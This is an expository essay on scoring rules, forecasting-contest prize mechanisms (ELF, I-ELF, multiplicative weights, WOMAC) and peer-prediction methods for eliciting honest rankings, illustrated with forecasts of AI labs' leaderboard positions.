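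In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2019) objects that a single result can't show which forecast was better. If a home win really has a 90% chance, a forecast of 90% is better than one of 100%, even when the home team wins. Someone who wants to bet on the home team not losing should turn each forecast into a probability of that event and score it separately. Wheatcroft also argues that a home win reveals almost nothing about how likely a draw was, so the probabilities of results that didn't happen should not affect the score. MacKay criticizes the Brier score for counting them. The log score is the only proper score that ignores them.

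Wheatcroft then tested how often each score identifies a perfect forecaster, using realistic probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches. For each simulated match, one set of probabilities generated the result and served as the perfect forecast, while a similar set from another match served as the imperfect one. When the two sets were very close, the log score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When they were further apart, the Brier score and the RPS did about equally well, and the log score generally still did best.

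This is good evidence for using the log score to find the best forecaster from limited data. It is weaker evidence against the RPS in general, because real contests have no perfect forecaster, and Wheatcroft leaves open which kinds of imperfect forecast each score favours. The advice is to score the gambler's event separately, but the RPS already does this. It scores "the home team wins" and "the home team doesn't lose" as two yes/no questions and adds the results. That seems the right thing to measure for readers who will use a place table to judge whether a lab will make the top three or the top five.

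How close a forecast comes to the actual place also matters more with many places than with three. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) gives an example in which the first of three categories is correct and two forecasts both give it 25%. The first forecast puts the remaining 75% on the second category, and the second puts it on the third. The Brier and log scores are the same for both forecasts, while the RPS penalizes the second twice as much. With ten labs, the log score would likewise be the same for a forecast that was one place out and one that was eight places out, if both gave the actual place the same probability.

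The question is still open. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024) says the choice should depend on the purpose of the forecast, and *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) reports both scores. Both are strictly proper, so neither gives a forecaster a reason to lie. A score can also give credit for nearness when the outcomes have no ordered scale. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* constructs strictly proper scores for outcomes linked in any network. An organiser could link each complete order to those one swap away to give credit for nearly correct orders.

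### Choosing a target for a single order

Some organisers want a single ranking from each forecaster, which is easier to submit and publish. They should first decide what that ranking should represent, then choose a score that rewards it. For example, the Kendall distance rewards the ranking with the fewest expected pairwise errors, and Spearman's correlation rewards ranking items by their mean place.

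If readers mainly care who will lead, the organiser can penalise each submitted order by the place it gave to the eventual leader. The expected penalty is the sum, over all labs, of each lab's chance of leading times its place in the submitted order. It is lowest when the labs are ordered from most to least likely to lead. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) proves more generally that when a score adds up each item's place times a value that depends on the outcome, the best order sorts the items by their expected values.

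With this target, the order below first place can look strange. If A-B-C has a 55% chance and C-B-A has a 45% chance, B is certain to finish second but has no chance of leading, so the best order is A-C-B. The question should therefore ask forecasters to sort the labs by their chance of leading, rather than predict the final order.

Some targets have no score that rewards honest answers. Lambert and Shoham (2009) found exactly when such a score exists for multiple-choice questions, which include any request for a single order. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, explain the condition geometrically. With three possible outcomes, such as sun, rain and snow, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The target divides the triangle into regions, one for each correct answer. A suitable score exists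 exactly when these regions form a power diagram, which means each answer can be given a point and a weight so that every belief belongs to the answer with the smallest squared distance from the belief to its point, minus its weight. For the question "which is most likely?", the points are the three corners and the weights are equal.

The condition and the earlier construction of proper scores from straight lines both rely on the expected score of a fixed answer being a linear function of the belief. Each answer's expected score therefore forms a flat surface over the possible beliefs, and the best answer for a given belief is the one whose surface is highest there. If an answer is best for two beliefs, it is also best for any average of them.

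Suppose the organiser asks, "Are you more than 55% sure of any one order?" Someone who believes 60% A-B-C and 40% B-C-A should say yes, and so should someone who believes the reverse. Any payment that makes yes the best answer for both also makes it the best answer for someone who holds the average of their beliefs, 50/50, and whose truthful answer is no. No payment can therefore make everyone answer honestly. The organiser can instead ask forecasters to name an order if they are more than 55% sure of it and otherwise abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, which works here with t = 0.55.

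A target that passes this test may still be impossible to elicit. The boundary between two regions fixes the difference between the scores of the two regions' answers, up to a multiplier, and these differences must sum to zero around any loop of regions. Borgwardt and Frongillo give a linear program for finding suitable multipliers, which determines whether a target can be elicited.

No score can elicit some natural kinds of forecast. Frongillo and Kash prove this for the smallest interval that contains a given share of the probability. An organiser who wants a range can instead ask for fixed percentiles, such as the 10th and 90th, as FluSight does.

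### Ties

When labs can tie, no score for a single strict order has a unique best report, so Werner's *Elicitability of Instance and Object Ranking* treats each pattern of ties and strict orderings as its own category. The task becomes a classification problem, and giving one point for a correct answer rewards reporting the most likely pattern. Three labs have 13 possible patterns, compared with six strict orders, and ten labs have 102,247,563 patterns.

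Probabilities make ties easier to handle. In a pairwise report, the organiser can count a tie as half a win, and the Brier score then rewards reporting the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie. In a place table, two labs that tie for first can each count as half first and half second, and the best entry is again the expected value, here the lab's expected share of that place. Drawing lots for the places rewards the same reports but adds luck to the scores. Any of these rules works if forecasters know it before they report.

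### A forecast of AI labs

To ask a workable question about how labs will rank on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an organiser has to specify the version of the index, the labs and the exact time at which the organiser will read the table. The organiser also has to state that each lab's best model counts, whether that includes a model open only to selected users, whether later corrections count, and what happens if two labs have the same rounded score. Finally, the organiser has to specify the form of the report and the scoring rule, such as a place table scored by the TRPS.

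The table shows how three place tables submitted on 28 October 2026 would have scored on 17 November. The order on the day they were submitted was Google (A), Anthropic (B), OpenAI (C).

| Forecast on 28 October | TRPS if the order stayed A-B-C | TRPS for the actual order, B-C-A |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of A-B-C | **0** | 0.67 |
| 60% A-B-C, 40% B-C-A | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Equal chances for everything | 0.22 | **0.22** |

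The certain forecaster did far worse than the others. The 60/40 forecaster finished just behind someone who claimed to know nothing, but a single outcome is weak evidence of who was better informed. A useful contest would repeat the question on many dates, spaced widely enough that a single release doesn't determine most of the answers.

### Forecasters who can influence the outcome

In his 1956 account of properness, John McCarthy assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. A lab that forecasts its own rank breaks this assumption, because it decides when to release its models.

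Suppose a lab has a 50% chance of leading if it releases a new model before the deadline and a 5% chance if it waits. With honest forecasts, its expected Brier penalty is 0.25 if it releases and 0.0475 if it waits, so the lab can improve its expected score by making its own failure more predictable. Few labs would give up first place for a better forecasting score, but an employee with a prize at stake and some control over the release date might be tempted. A lab may also have a motive that no forecasting score can offset, such as attracting customers by predicting that it will lead.

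Even an outsider's forecast can influence the result if people act on it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that there may then be no correct forecast. For example, a lab might rush out a model and take the lead if forecasters give it a chance of 50% or less, but wait and lose if they give it a higher chance. No probability is correct in this case, because the lab wins after any forecast of 50% or less and loses after any higher one.

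One possible remedy is to ask for two forecasts, the lab's chance of leading if it releases the model and its chance if it doesn't. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the release, both questions have correct answers. But an ordinary proper score may still reward lying. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision maker will choose whichever of two options the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. The true chances of success are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks the first option, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. But if the forecaster claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second. The false forecast is never tested because the first option isn't tried, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19 because the second option's outcome is easier to predict.

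Boeken and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, no ordinary scoring rule remains proper when forecasts can affect outcomes in this way, apart from trivial ones such as a constant payment. Their remedies need more than a forecast and an outcome:

- The decision maker can pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen option turns out. Adding a small proper score makes the forecast for that option accurate too, if the options differ enough in value.
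- The organiser can estimate how far the forecast was from the true probability and ignore the uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. This takes at least two observed outcomes for every option that occurs.
- The decision maker can choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the choice that was made.

None of these suits a leaderboard that is read once on a fixed date when labs choose their own release dates. The organiser can keep all forecasts sealed until that date so that labs can't react to them, and bar each lab's staff from answering questions about their own lab.

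## Prize rules that keep competing forecasters honest

The TRPS rewards an honest place table only if forecasters try to maximise their expected score. If the organiser gives a single prize to whoever scores best, forecasters have the same reason to gamble as in any other contest. The organiser can remove that reason and still give a single prize by making each forecaster's chance of winning a linear function of their score.

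### Subtracting the other forecasters' scores

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each forecaster their own proper score minus the average of the others' scores. The Peer score works the same way. The payments add up to zero, so forecasters can use the rule to bet among themselves. An organiser with a fixed budget can add the same sum to every payment and know the total cost in advance.

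Consider again the two forecasters, the first of whom gives an event an 80% chance and the second 90%. Let the score be one minus the Brier penalty, so that it runs from 0 to 1. If both are honest and the event happens, they score 0.96 and 0.99, and the first pays the second 0.03. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.36 and 0.19, and the second pays the first 0.17. By their own beliefs, each expects to gain 0.01, so both would be willing to take part.

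As with the Peer score, subtracting the others' average score keeps honesty the best strategy, even for a forecaster who thinks the others know more. The others' scores may depend on the outcome, but this forecaster's report can't change them.

Dividing each forecaster's score by the sum of everyone's scores would also split a fixed prize, but forecasters could then gain by misreporting their beliefs. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes 50% and knows that the only rival will report 100%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and the forecaster gets the whole prize, as long as they reported less than 100%. Their report therefore affects their share only if the event happens, so they gain by raising it. Reporting 50% honestly gives them an average share of 71%, while reporting 80% gives them 74%. AUC has the same problem, because its divisor also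 depends on the outcome.

Multiplying a forecaster's score by something that depends on the outcome can also reward dishonesty. Witkowski and colleagues examine a published rule that scales each forecaster's score by other forecasters' reports. The rule rewards honesty if those reports are fixed, but well-informed rivals tend to report higher probabilities for events that happen. As a result, an expert in their example who believes 80% does best by reporting 84%.

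### ELF: a lottery weighted by scores

Witkowski and colleagues turn Kilgour and Gerchak's payments into chances of winning one prize. They call their rule the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (own score − average of the others' scores)/n.

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning the prize, and that chance rises or falls depending on how they score relative to the others. The chances are never negative and always add up to one. The table shows the first forecaster's chances when the rival reports 90%.

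| Report, given a belief of 80% | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance under ELF | Overall chance if the best score wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.485 | 0.585 | **0.505** | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.494 | **0.80** |

Exaggerating now lowers the chance of winning instead of quadrupling it. Forecasters don't need to guess what their rivals will report. Their attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because they can only win or lose.

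ELF works with any proper score that has an upper and lower limit, so an organiser can use it for place tables. If the score is one minus the TRPS, the forecaster in the AI labs contest who was certain of A-B-C would have had a 19% chance of winning on 17 November, the 60/40 forecaster 40%, and the one who gave everything equal chances 41%.

With several questions, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them, which is equivalent to picking one question at random and holding its lottery. Honesty is still the best strategy even if the questions are closely related.

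### The price of honesty

Among n forecasters, ELF gives each one at most a 2/n chance of winning, and a forecaster reaches that maximum only with a perfect score when everyone else gets zero. In a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster loses at least 98% of the time. Adding questions doesn't help, because the overall chance is an average of chances that are each at most 2%.

Knowledge therefore improves an entrant's chance of winning very little. Suppose 99 of 100 entrants know that one side of each question has an 80% chance, while the last knows nothing and always says 50%. The uninformed entrant has about a 0.91% chance of winning, and each expert has about a 1.00% chance. An expert who exaggerates to 95% lowers their chance by only about 0.02 percentage points. Honesty is strictly the best strategy, but entrants have little reason to work this out or to spend weeks improving their forecasts.

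Witkowski and colleagues prove that, with two forecasters and one event, no strictly incentive compatible rule can ever pick the more accurate forecaster more often than ELF does, under some mild conditions. The rule must treat all entrants alike, respond smoothly to changes in their reports, and always give the more accurate forecaster the better chance of winning.

They also prove that no smooth, honest rule that treats entrants alike can always favour the forecaster who is more accurate by the log score. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and one forecaster reports 0% while the other reports 10%. The first has an expected log score of minus infinity, so the second is more accurate by that measure. But under ELF with the Brier score, the first has a 50.4% chance of winning. Chances of winning lie between 0 and 1, so they can't reflect an unlimited penalty. An organiser who most wants to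 penalise false certainty therefore can't do so fully with an honest prize.

### I-ELF: one lottery per question

Witkowski and colleagues' second rule, I-ELF, holds a separate ELF lottery for each question and gives the winner one point. The forecaster with the most points gets the prize. A more accurate forecaster has a better chance of winning each point on average. As the number of questions grows, luck evens out and the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%.

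The proof of honesty assumes that forecasters see the questions as independent, meaning that learning the outcome of one question or the reports on it would not change their beliefs about the others. Under this assumption, forecasters maximize their chance of winning the prize by maximizing their chance of winning each point.

If the questions are related, a point can matter more under one outcome than under the other. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a single model release will settle most of a contest's questions, and expects to be far behind if it happens but in a close race if it doesn't. An extra point would then matter only if the release doesn't happen, so the forecaster has a better chance of winning by answering the remaining questions as if the release were less likely than they believe. Contests about AI progress would often have this problem. ELF avoids it but can't reliably pick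 the best forecaster.

I-ELF is impractical for a typical contest even when events are independent. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) compare its requirements with Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest, which they count as having 442 forecasters and 2,278 events. The events were possible games, and only 63 of them counted towards the score. I-ELF would have held one lottery for each of those 63 games, so at least 379 of the 442 forecasters would have finished with no points. Even a perfect forecaster would have won fewer than 0.3 points on average.

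### Nearly honest rules that need fewer questions

Witkowski and colleagues' proof requires a number of questions that grows roughly with the square of n, the number of forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues reduce this growth to n log n and prove that no similar rule that awards one point per question can do better. If all the forecasters were honest anyway, giving the prize to the best total score would require a number of questions that grows only with log n.

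Frongillo and colleagues get the same slow growth from a rule that keeps forecasters nearly honest. Multiplicative weights, a standard method in machine learning, gives each forecaster a chance of winning proportional to e^(η × total score), where η is a small number chosen by the organiser. One question can change a total by at most one point, and over that range the chance of winning is almost linear in the score. The researchers prove that for any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief, some other report gives a better chance of winning whatever the rivals do.

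The table gives the number of questions that guarantees a 95% chance of picking a good forecaster from a field of 100. A forecaster counts as good if their average Brier penalty is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. That is a generous margin, slightly more than the expected gap in penalty between a forecaster who knows that one side has an 80% chance and one who always says 50%.

| Prize rule | Are entrants honest? | Growth with the number of entrants | Questions that guarantee 95% |
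|---|---|---|---|
| Best total score wins | Not in general, but the guarantee assumes it | log n | 1,520 |
| I-ELF, original proof | Yes, if questions are independent | n² log n | 16 million |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.0025 | To within 1 percentage point | log n | 166,000 |

These guarantees cover the worst case. If every rival is exactly 0.1 behind the best forecaster, I-ELF needs about 200,000 questions and multiplicative weights about 30,000, by a rough calculation. Raising η to 0.0125 cuts the 30,000 to about 6,000, but allows misreports of up to five percentage points. Frongillo and colleagues point out that a smaller η also gives entrants less reason to spend time studying their rivals.

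The organiser can instead add a suitable kind of random noise to each total score and give the prize to the forecaster with the highest result. This works about as well, is easier to explain, and makes it clearer why these rules discourage gambling. Exaggeration helps a forecaster win by making their total more variable, but it also lowers their expected score. With the noise added, every total is already so variable that a little more variability barely matters, while the lower expected score still reduces the forecaster's chance of winning.

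*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) extends this approach to related questions. If each question is related to at most b others, the number of questions needed grows with b², so allowing ten related questions instead of one could require 100 times as many. Nobody knows whether a rule that makes honest forecasting exactly optimal can match the log n growth.

Some organisers need to choose a forecaster to rely on each day, rather than one to reward at the end. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, adapt I-ELF to this by rerunning all the past lotteries each day and following whoever wins the most. Forecasters who want to be chosen on any later day do best by reporting honestly. The extra error compared with always following the best forecaster grows roughly with the square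 root of days × forecasters, so the average extra error per day shrinks towards zero. With multiplicative weights, the extra error depends much less on the number of forecasters, and Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no rule that makes honesty exactly optimal can match this.

### Ranking forecasters and AI models

An organiser can use I-ELF to rank forecasters by the number of lotteries they have won. Witkowski and colleagues explain that honesty remains the best strategy as long as each forecaster prefers a higher place to a lower one, because winning another lottery can never lower a forecaster's place. The organiser can then give first, second and third prizes, and with enough questions the ranking will match the order of accuracy.

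The same method would work for a leaderboard of AI forecasters whose developers want to rank high. Models can answer far more questions than people, but ranking them reliably could still take thousands. Suppose two models differ by 0.02 in Brier penalty, about as much as training improved the model in Turtel and colleagues' experiment, which tested its models on 965 questions. The better model would need about 7,000 independent questions to have a 95% chance of winning more lotteries than the other. With ten models, nine of them 0.02 behind the best, it would take more than 200,000 questions to put the best one first with the same reliability.

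If the organiser added up each model's chances of winning instead of drawing winners, this would avoid the noise but bring back the incentive to gamble. That total is a linear function of the model's total score, so the order would be the same as on an ordinary leaderboard.

Publishing the scores next to the lottery results would cause a similar problem. Customers and journalists would rank the models by score, and a developer who cared about that ranking would try to win it. A lottery makes forecasters honest only to the extent that the lottery prize is what they want. A cash prize may be enough of an incentive, but publicity is probably worth more to a company that sells AI models. The organiser would therefore have to keep the individual scores secret, which would make the leaderboard less informative and harder to check.

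### Objections to lottery prizes

Awarding the prize by lottery can make a contest of skill harder to promote. Witkowski and colleagues argue that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments, and cite the million-dollar Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings. But that prize went to the best entry, and "up to a 2% chance of a million dollars" would probably have attracted fewer experts. An organiser who doesn't need a single winner can divide the money in proportion to each entrant's chance of winning under ELF instead of holding a lottery. With $10,000 and 100 entrants, each would receive between nothing and $200. The incentives are the same for anyone who wants to maximize their expected winnings, but the organiser has to make up to 100 payments.

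Entrants also have to trust the draw. Witkowski and colleagues note that both of their rules can be computed in an ordinary spreadsheet, so anyone with the forecasts can check each entrant's chance of winning. For I-ELF, the organiser should wait until all forecasts are in before drawing any winners, since entrants who knew who was ahead could adjust their later forecasts. If the draw used a random number published by an outside body after forecasting closed, everyone could check the draw itself.

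Multiple accounts are a more serious problem. Every account starts with an equal chance, so an average forecaster in a field of ten who opens a second account raises their chance from 10% to about 18%. Under ELF, the cheater should still report honestly on both accounts, because their combined chance rises with the score of each. But the second account takes chances from everyone else, and cheating this way would be especially easy with AI bots, which their makers can quickly copy. The organiser could limit entries to one per person or company and check identities. Alternatively, entrants could pay Kilgour and Gerchak's sums to each other with nothing added. A second account would then get no free share of the prize, and would make money only for someone who forecasts better than average. However, entrants could lose money under this rule.

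Collusion distorts the forecasts. Suppose two of ten entrants would honestly report 60% and 90%. If they both report 75% instead, their combined Brier penalty falls by 0.045 whatever the outcome. This raises their combined chance of winning by 0.4 percentage points, and the organiser no longer learns that they disagreed. The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy doesn't cover this case because it assumes each entrant acts alone. The gain is small, and zero with only two entrants. Colluders in a winner-take-all contest can do more damage by betting on opposite outcomes and sharing the prize.

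People may also misreport because they don't understand the rule. ELF pays entrants in chances of winning a fixed prize, like the binarized scoring rule that Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested. Their participants were more honest when they didn't see the details of the payoffs. An organiser might do better to tell entrants that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, and leave the formula to an appendix.

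### Simulations and a rule without a lottery

Monroe and colleagues write that the use of these rules "remains rare", and Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful competition that has used I-ELF or the approach based on multiplicative weights. They think one important reason is that organisers dislike randomness. Other random prizes do exist, but they lack these guarantees. Witkowski and colleagues mention a market for rating instructors that gave all traders above a certain place on the leaderboard the same chance of winning, so someone just below the cut-off still had a reason to gamble.

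The evidence on how well the rules choose a winner therefore comes from simulations. *The randomness in prediction tournaments* (De Vries, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared ELF, I-ELF and the usual contest with WOMAC, the rule that Srinivasan and colleagues propose. ELF and I-ELF made the choice of winner much more random, especially when the forecasters were close in accuracy, and I-ELF needed an unrealistic number of questions to pick the best forecaster reliably. WOMAC picked the best forecaster more often than ELF or I-ELF in every setting.

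WOMAC, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", scores each forecast by its squared distance from a combination of the other forecasters' reports, without a lottery. The organiser chooses the combination that best fits the outcomes of the other questions, for example by averaging the most accurate forecasters' reports. Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. An expert who said 6% gets a very poor score in an ordinary contest, but a very good one under WOMAC if the combined forecast is 4%. On real forecasting data, Srinivasan and colleagues found that WOMAC scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did.

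WOMAC's case for honesty is weaker than ELF's. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium if the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities, which no organiser knows. They say that WOMAC is too complex to analyse directly, and Witkowski and colleagues' theorem rules out strict incentive compatibility for any rule without randomness. WOMAC may also penalise a forecaster who knows something the others don't, because it compares that person's forecast with theirs.

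## Eliciting honest rankings when no outcome can be checked

The scoring and prize rules for forecasts all need an outcome, but some rankings have no outcome to check. A leaderboard can show which lab leads a particular index, but nothing will settle which lab is most capable overall, or which of three chatbot answers is best. AI companies still collect such judgements to train their models. An organiser who wants honest judgements can only check each person's report against other people's.

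### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays people based on how their reports relate to other people's. The simplest version pays for agreement, which can tempt a rater to hide a minority view. Suppose raters label chatbot answers "good" or "bad", and most answers look good to most raters. One rater thinks an answer is bad but expects only 40% of the others to say so. That rater then has a 40% chance of being paid for saying "bad" and a 60% chance for saying "good".

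*Eliciting Informative Feedback*, the 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser that introduced peer prediction, uses a proper scoring rule to reward honest labels when no outcome can be checked. The organiser turns each label into a forecast of another rater's label and scores the forecast. Suppose raters who think an answer is bad expect 40% of others to call it bad, while raters who think it is good expect 10%. The label "bad" then counts as a forecast of 40%, and "good" as a forecast of 10%. A rater who thinks the answer is bad has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24 for the honest label, "bad", and 0.33 for "good".

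This method requires the organiser to know the 40% and the 10%. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) instead asks raters to predict the others' answers too, and rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Under the 2005 method, raters can also do well by all saying "good" whatever they see, because each then gets a penalty of only 0.01, less than an honest rater can expect. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty is typically not the equilibrium that pays best. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) proves that no payment rule makes honesty a strict equilibrium for every set of prior beliefs, so every version of peer prediction needs some assumption about what raters believe.

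Raters also see more than a label can express. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, give an example in which raters see quality on a continuous scale with an average of 0 and should say "high" above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, a rater who sees 0.11 thinks a peer has only a 48% chance of saying "high", so saying "low" pays better if payment depends on agreement. When such raters switch, the threshold in effect rises, giving raters just above it the same incentive, and this continues until everyone says "low".

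### The Kendall mechanism

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, prove that rewarding agreement can elicit honest rankings. Each ranker orders all the items and is compared with every other ranker on every pair of items, gaining a point if their orders agree on the pair and losing a point if they don't. The score from one peer is therefore the number of pairs minus twice the Kendall distance, which is the number of pairs on which the two orders disagree. Someone who submits A-B-C gets 3 points from a peer who submits the same order, 1 from a peer who submits B-A-C, and −3 from one who submits C-B-A. If there are too many items for everyone to rank, each ranker orders a subset and is scored against one randomly chosen peer on the pairs that both ranked.

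The key assumption is that, whatever a ranker has seen, a peer is more likely to agree than disagree with each of the ranker's honest comparisons. This is more plausible for pairs than for labels, because raters may expect most answers to be "good" before they read any. If nothing distinguishes A from B beforehand, a peer is equally likely to put either one first, and any honest evidence for A makes the peer more likely to put A first than B.

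Chen and colleagues derive this property from more basic conditions. Before anyone evaluates the items, each must be equally likely to hold any position in the true order. Rankers must judge items without regard to their labels, and must be more likely to see two items in their true order than in the reverse order. Their errors must also be independent once the true order is fixed, though some rankers can be more accurate than others.

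The standard Mallows, Thurstone and Plackett-Luce models all meet these conditions. In the Mallows model, each ranker sees a whole order, and the probability of seeing a given order shrinks by a constant factor for each pair that is in the wrong order. In the Thurstone model, each item has a true quality, and rankers see that quality plus normally distributed noise.

Noise with frequent extreme errors can make the assumption false. In a case adapted from the paper, a ranker knows that two items cost 0 and 2 but not which is which, and sees noisy cost estimates of −5 and −4. With Cauchy noise, which is of this kind, the item that looks cheaper has a 53% chance of being the more expensive one, because errors of 7 and 4 are more likely together than errors of 5 and 6.

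### A better distribution of payments

Suppose rankers follow a Mallows model in which each wrongly ordered pair halves a ranking's probability. Someone who sees A-B-C then thinks a peer has a 56% chance of putting A above B, the same chance of putting B above C, and a 62% chance of putting A above C. The table shows what this person can expect from one honest peer.

| Order submitted after seeing A-B-C | Chance of 3 points | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least −1 | Average |
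|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C (honest) | **24%** | **62%** | **89%** | **0.50** |
| B-A-C | 19% | 56% | 86% | 0.24 |
| C-B-A | 11% | 38% | 76% | −0.50 |

The honest order is best in every column. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no other order ever has a better chance of earning at least any given amount if everyone else is honest. So honesty is best for anyone who prefers more money to less, including people who dislike risk and people who only need a minimum score to be rehired.

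The proof turns a dishonest order into the honest one by swapping adjacent items. Each swap changes the ranker's order for only that pair. The ranker gains six points if three more peers support the change than oppose it, and loses six if three more oppose it than support it. The assumptions make the gain at least as likely as the loss, so no swap makes the distribution of payments worse.

When people rank different subsets, paying them for agreement with all their peers would break this guarantee. Suppose the ranker who saw A-B-C has three peers. One compared A with B, another compared A with C, and both are always right. The third compared B with C and guesses. Reporting the honest order then carries a 7.1% chance of the lowest possible payment, but reporting B-A-C carries only a 4.8% chance. Honesty still pays best on average, but someone who mainly wanted to avoid the lowest payment would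 lie. Paying for agreement with one randomly chosen peer removes this problem.

Most peer-prediction rules guarantee only that honesty maximises a ranker's average payment. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) found that no earlier rule gave a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given payment, without strong assumptions. An organiser can add this guarantee by turning scores into chances of winning a fixed prize, as ELF does, but the lottery makes payments a noisier measure of work quality. Even with the stronger guarantee, honesty may not be the best way to win a prize for the highest-paid ranker, because each person's ranking also affects what the others earn.

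### Why Kendall distance works here

When forecasters in a contest must submit the most likely final order, scoring them by Kendall distance can reward a different one. Under the Kendall mechanism, rankers instead report the order in which the items appear to them. The mechanism also assumes that someone who sees A-B-C thinks a peer will probably agree on all three pairs. This rules out the beliefs that cause the mismatch, so the honest order also has the fewest expected disagreements.

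This comparison with forecasting contests follows from Chen and colleagues' proof, though they don't make it themselves. They also show that the assumption matters for more than this one rule. If rankers are more likely to see some pair in the wrong order than in the right one, then in some cases no rule from a broad and natural class of fixed payments for matching a peer makes honesty an equilibrium.

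### Coordinated rankings

The guarantee covers only one person deviating while everyone else is honest. If everyone submits the same fixed order, such as alphabetical order, they all get the maximum payment, which in the example above is 3 points per peer instead of an average of 0.50. People may well try this. Participants coordinated in *Trick or treat* (2014), the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, which tested an earlier rule in a repeated game.

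Chen and colleagues suggest showing the items to each ranker under random labels, and rephrasing chatbot answers so that rankers can't identify them. If rankers can then tell the items apart only by quality, honest ranking pays the most on average. The only other way to earn as much is for everyone in the group to reverse their honest order.

### Tests on simulated and real rankings

Chen and colleagues simulated 25 rankers and 30 items, running 600 trials under each of the Thurstone and Mallows models. Honest rankers had a better distribution of payments than a lone ranker who submitted a random, fixed, reversed or partly shuffled order. The partly shuffled order came closest to matching honest payments. The simulated rankers were designed to meet the proof's assumptions, so the result mainly confirms the proof.

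The harder test used real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with 25 rankings in each trial. The assumptions may not hold for these rankings because tastes differ. The real rankings generally earned more than altered ones, but not at every payment level. When Chen and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring items in one person's ranking, up to 45 times, that person's average payment fell as the number of swaps grew. The test can't show that the rule makes people honest, because nobody chose a ranking with these payments in mind.

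The simulations also measured each rule's sensitivity, which is how sharply a ranker's average payment falls as their judgement gets noisier, relative to the payment's random variation. With many items, the Kendall mechanism was the most sensitive of the seven rules tested on the Thurstone model and of the three tested on the Mallows model.

### Paying for a single comparison

An earlier rule, the bonus-penalty mechanism in *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024), requires much less work from each person, who compares only one pair. Suppose someone compares A with B, while one peer compares C with B and another compares C with A. If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A.

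| Peers' answers | Payment for "A beats B" | Payment for "B beats A" |
|---|---|---|
| A beats C, and C beats B | +2 | −2 |
| C beats both | 0 | 0 |
| C loses to both | 0 | 0 |
| B beats C, and C beats A | −2 | +2 |

This rule assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more reliably. It also assumes that everyone's judgements follow the same probabilities, whereas the Kendall mechanism allows rankers to differ in accuracy. The proof, which covers only average payments, shows that under these assumptions honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. If everyone ignores what they see, they earn nothing on average, so this rule rewards blind agreement less than the Kendall mechanism does.

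Chen, Feng and Yu also used the sushi data and found that over 75% of 249 people would have earned a positive payment with their real preferences, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. The test was favourable because they chose women of similar age and regional background to limit disagreements in taste.

### Rankings of AI capability

Chen and colleagues warn that their mechanism works less well when rankers can coordinate on something other than quality. Their example is reviewers who rank work by its authors' institutions. They don't discuss rankings of AI labs, but a lab's well-known brand could have the same effect.

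Suppose 80% of rankers put a famous lab above a little-known one. One ranker tests both labs' models and finds that the little-known lab's is better. The ranker now thinks a peer has a 35% chance of agreeing, up from only 20% before the test. Reporting the result honestly would therefore lose the ranker 0.3 points per peer on average, while putting the famous lab first would gain 0.3. A ranker who doesn't believe shared hype but expects that others do has the same incentive to report dishonestly. If everyone believes the hype, honest reports may still score highest, but agreement among rankers no longer shows which lab is better.

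Rankers may also disagree about what "most capable" means. Chen, Feng and Yu warn that their mechanism can fail when preferences are polarised, for example when some phone buyers want the newest technology and others want stability and a low price. The same problem could arise for a ranker who cares mostly about coding when the other rankers care mostly about writing, and it would affect the Kendall mechanism too.

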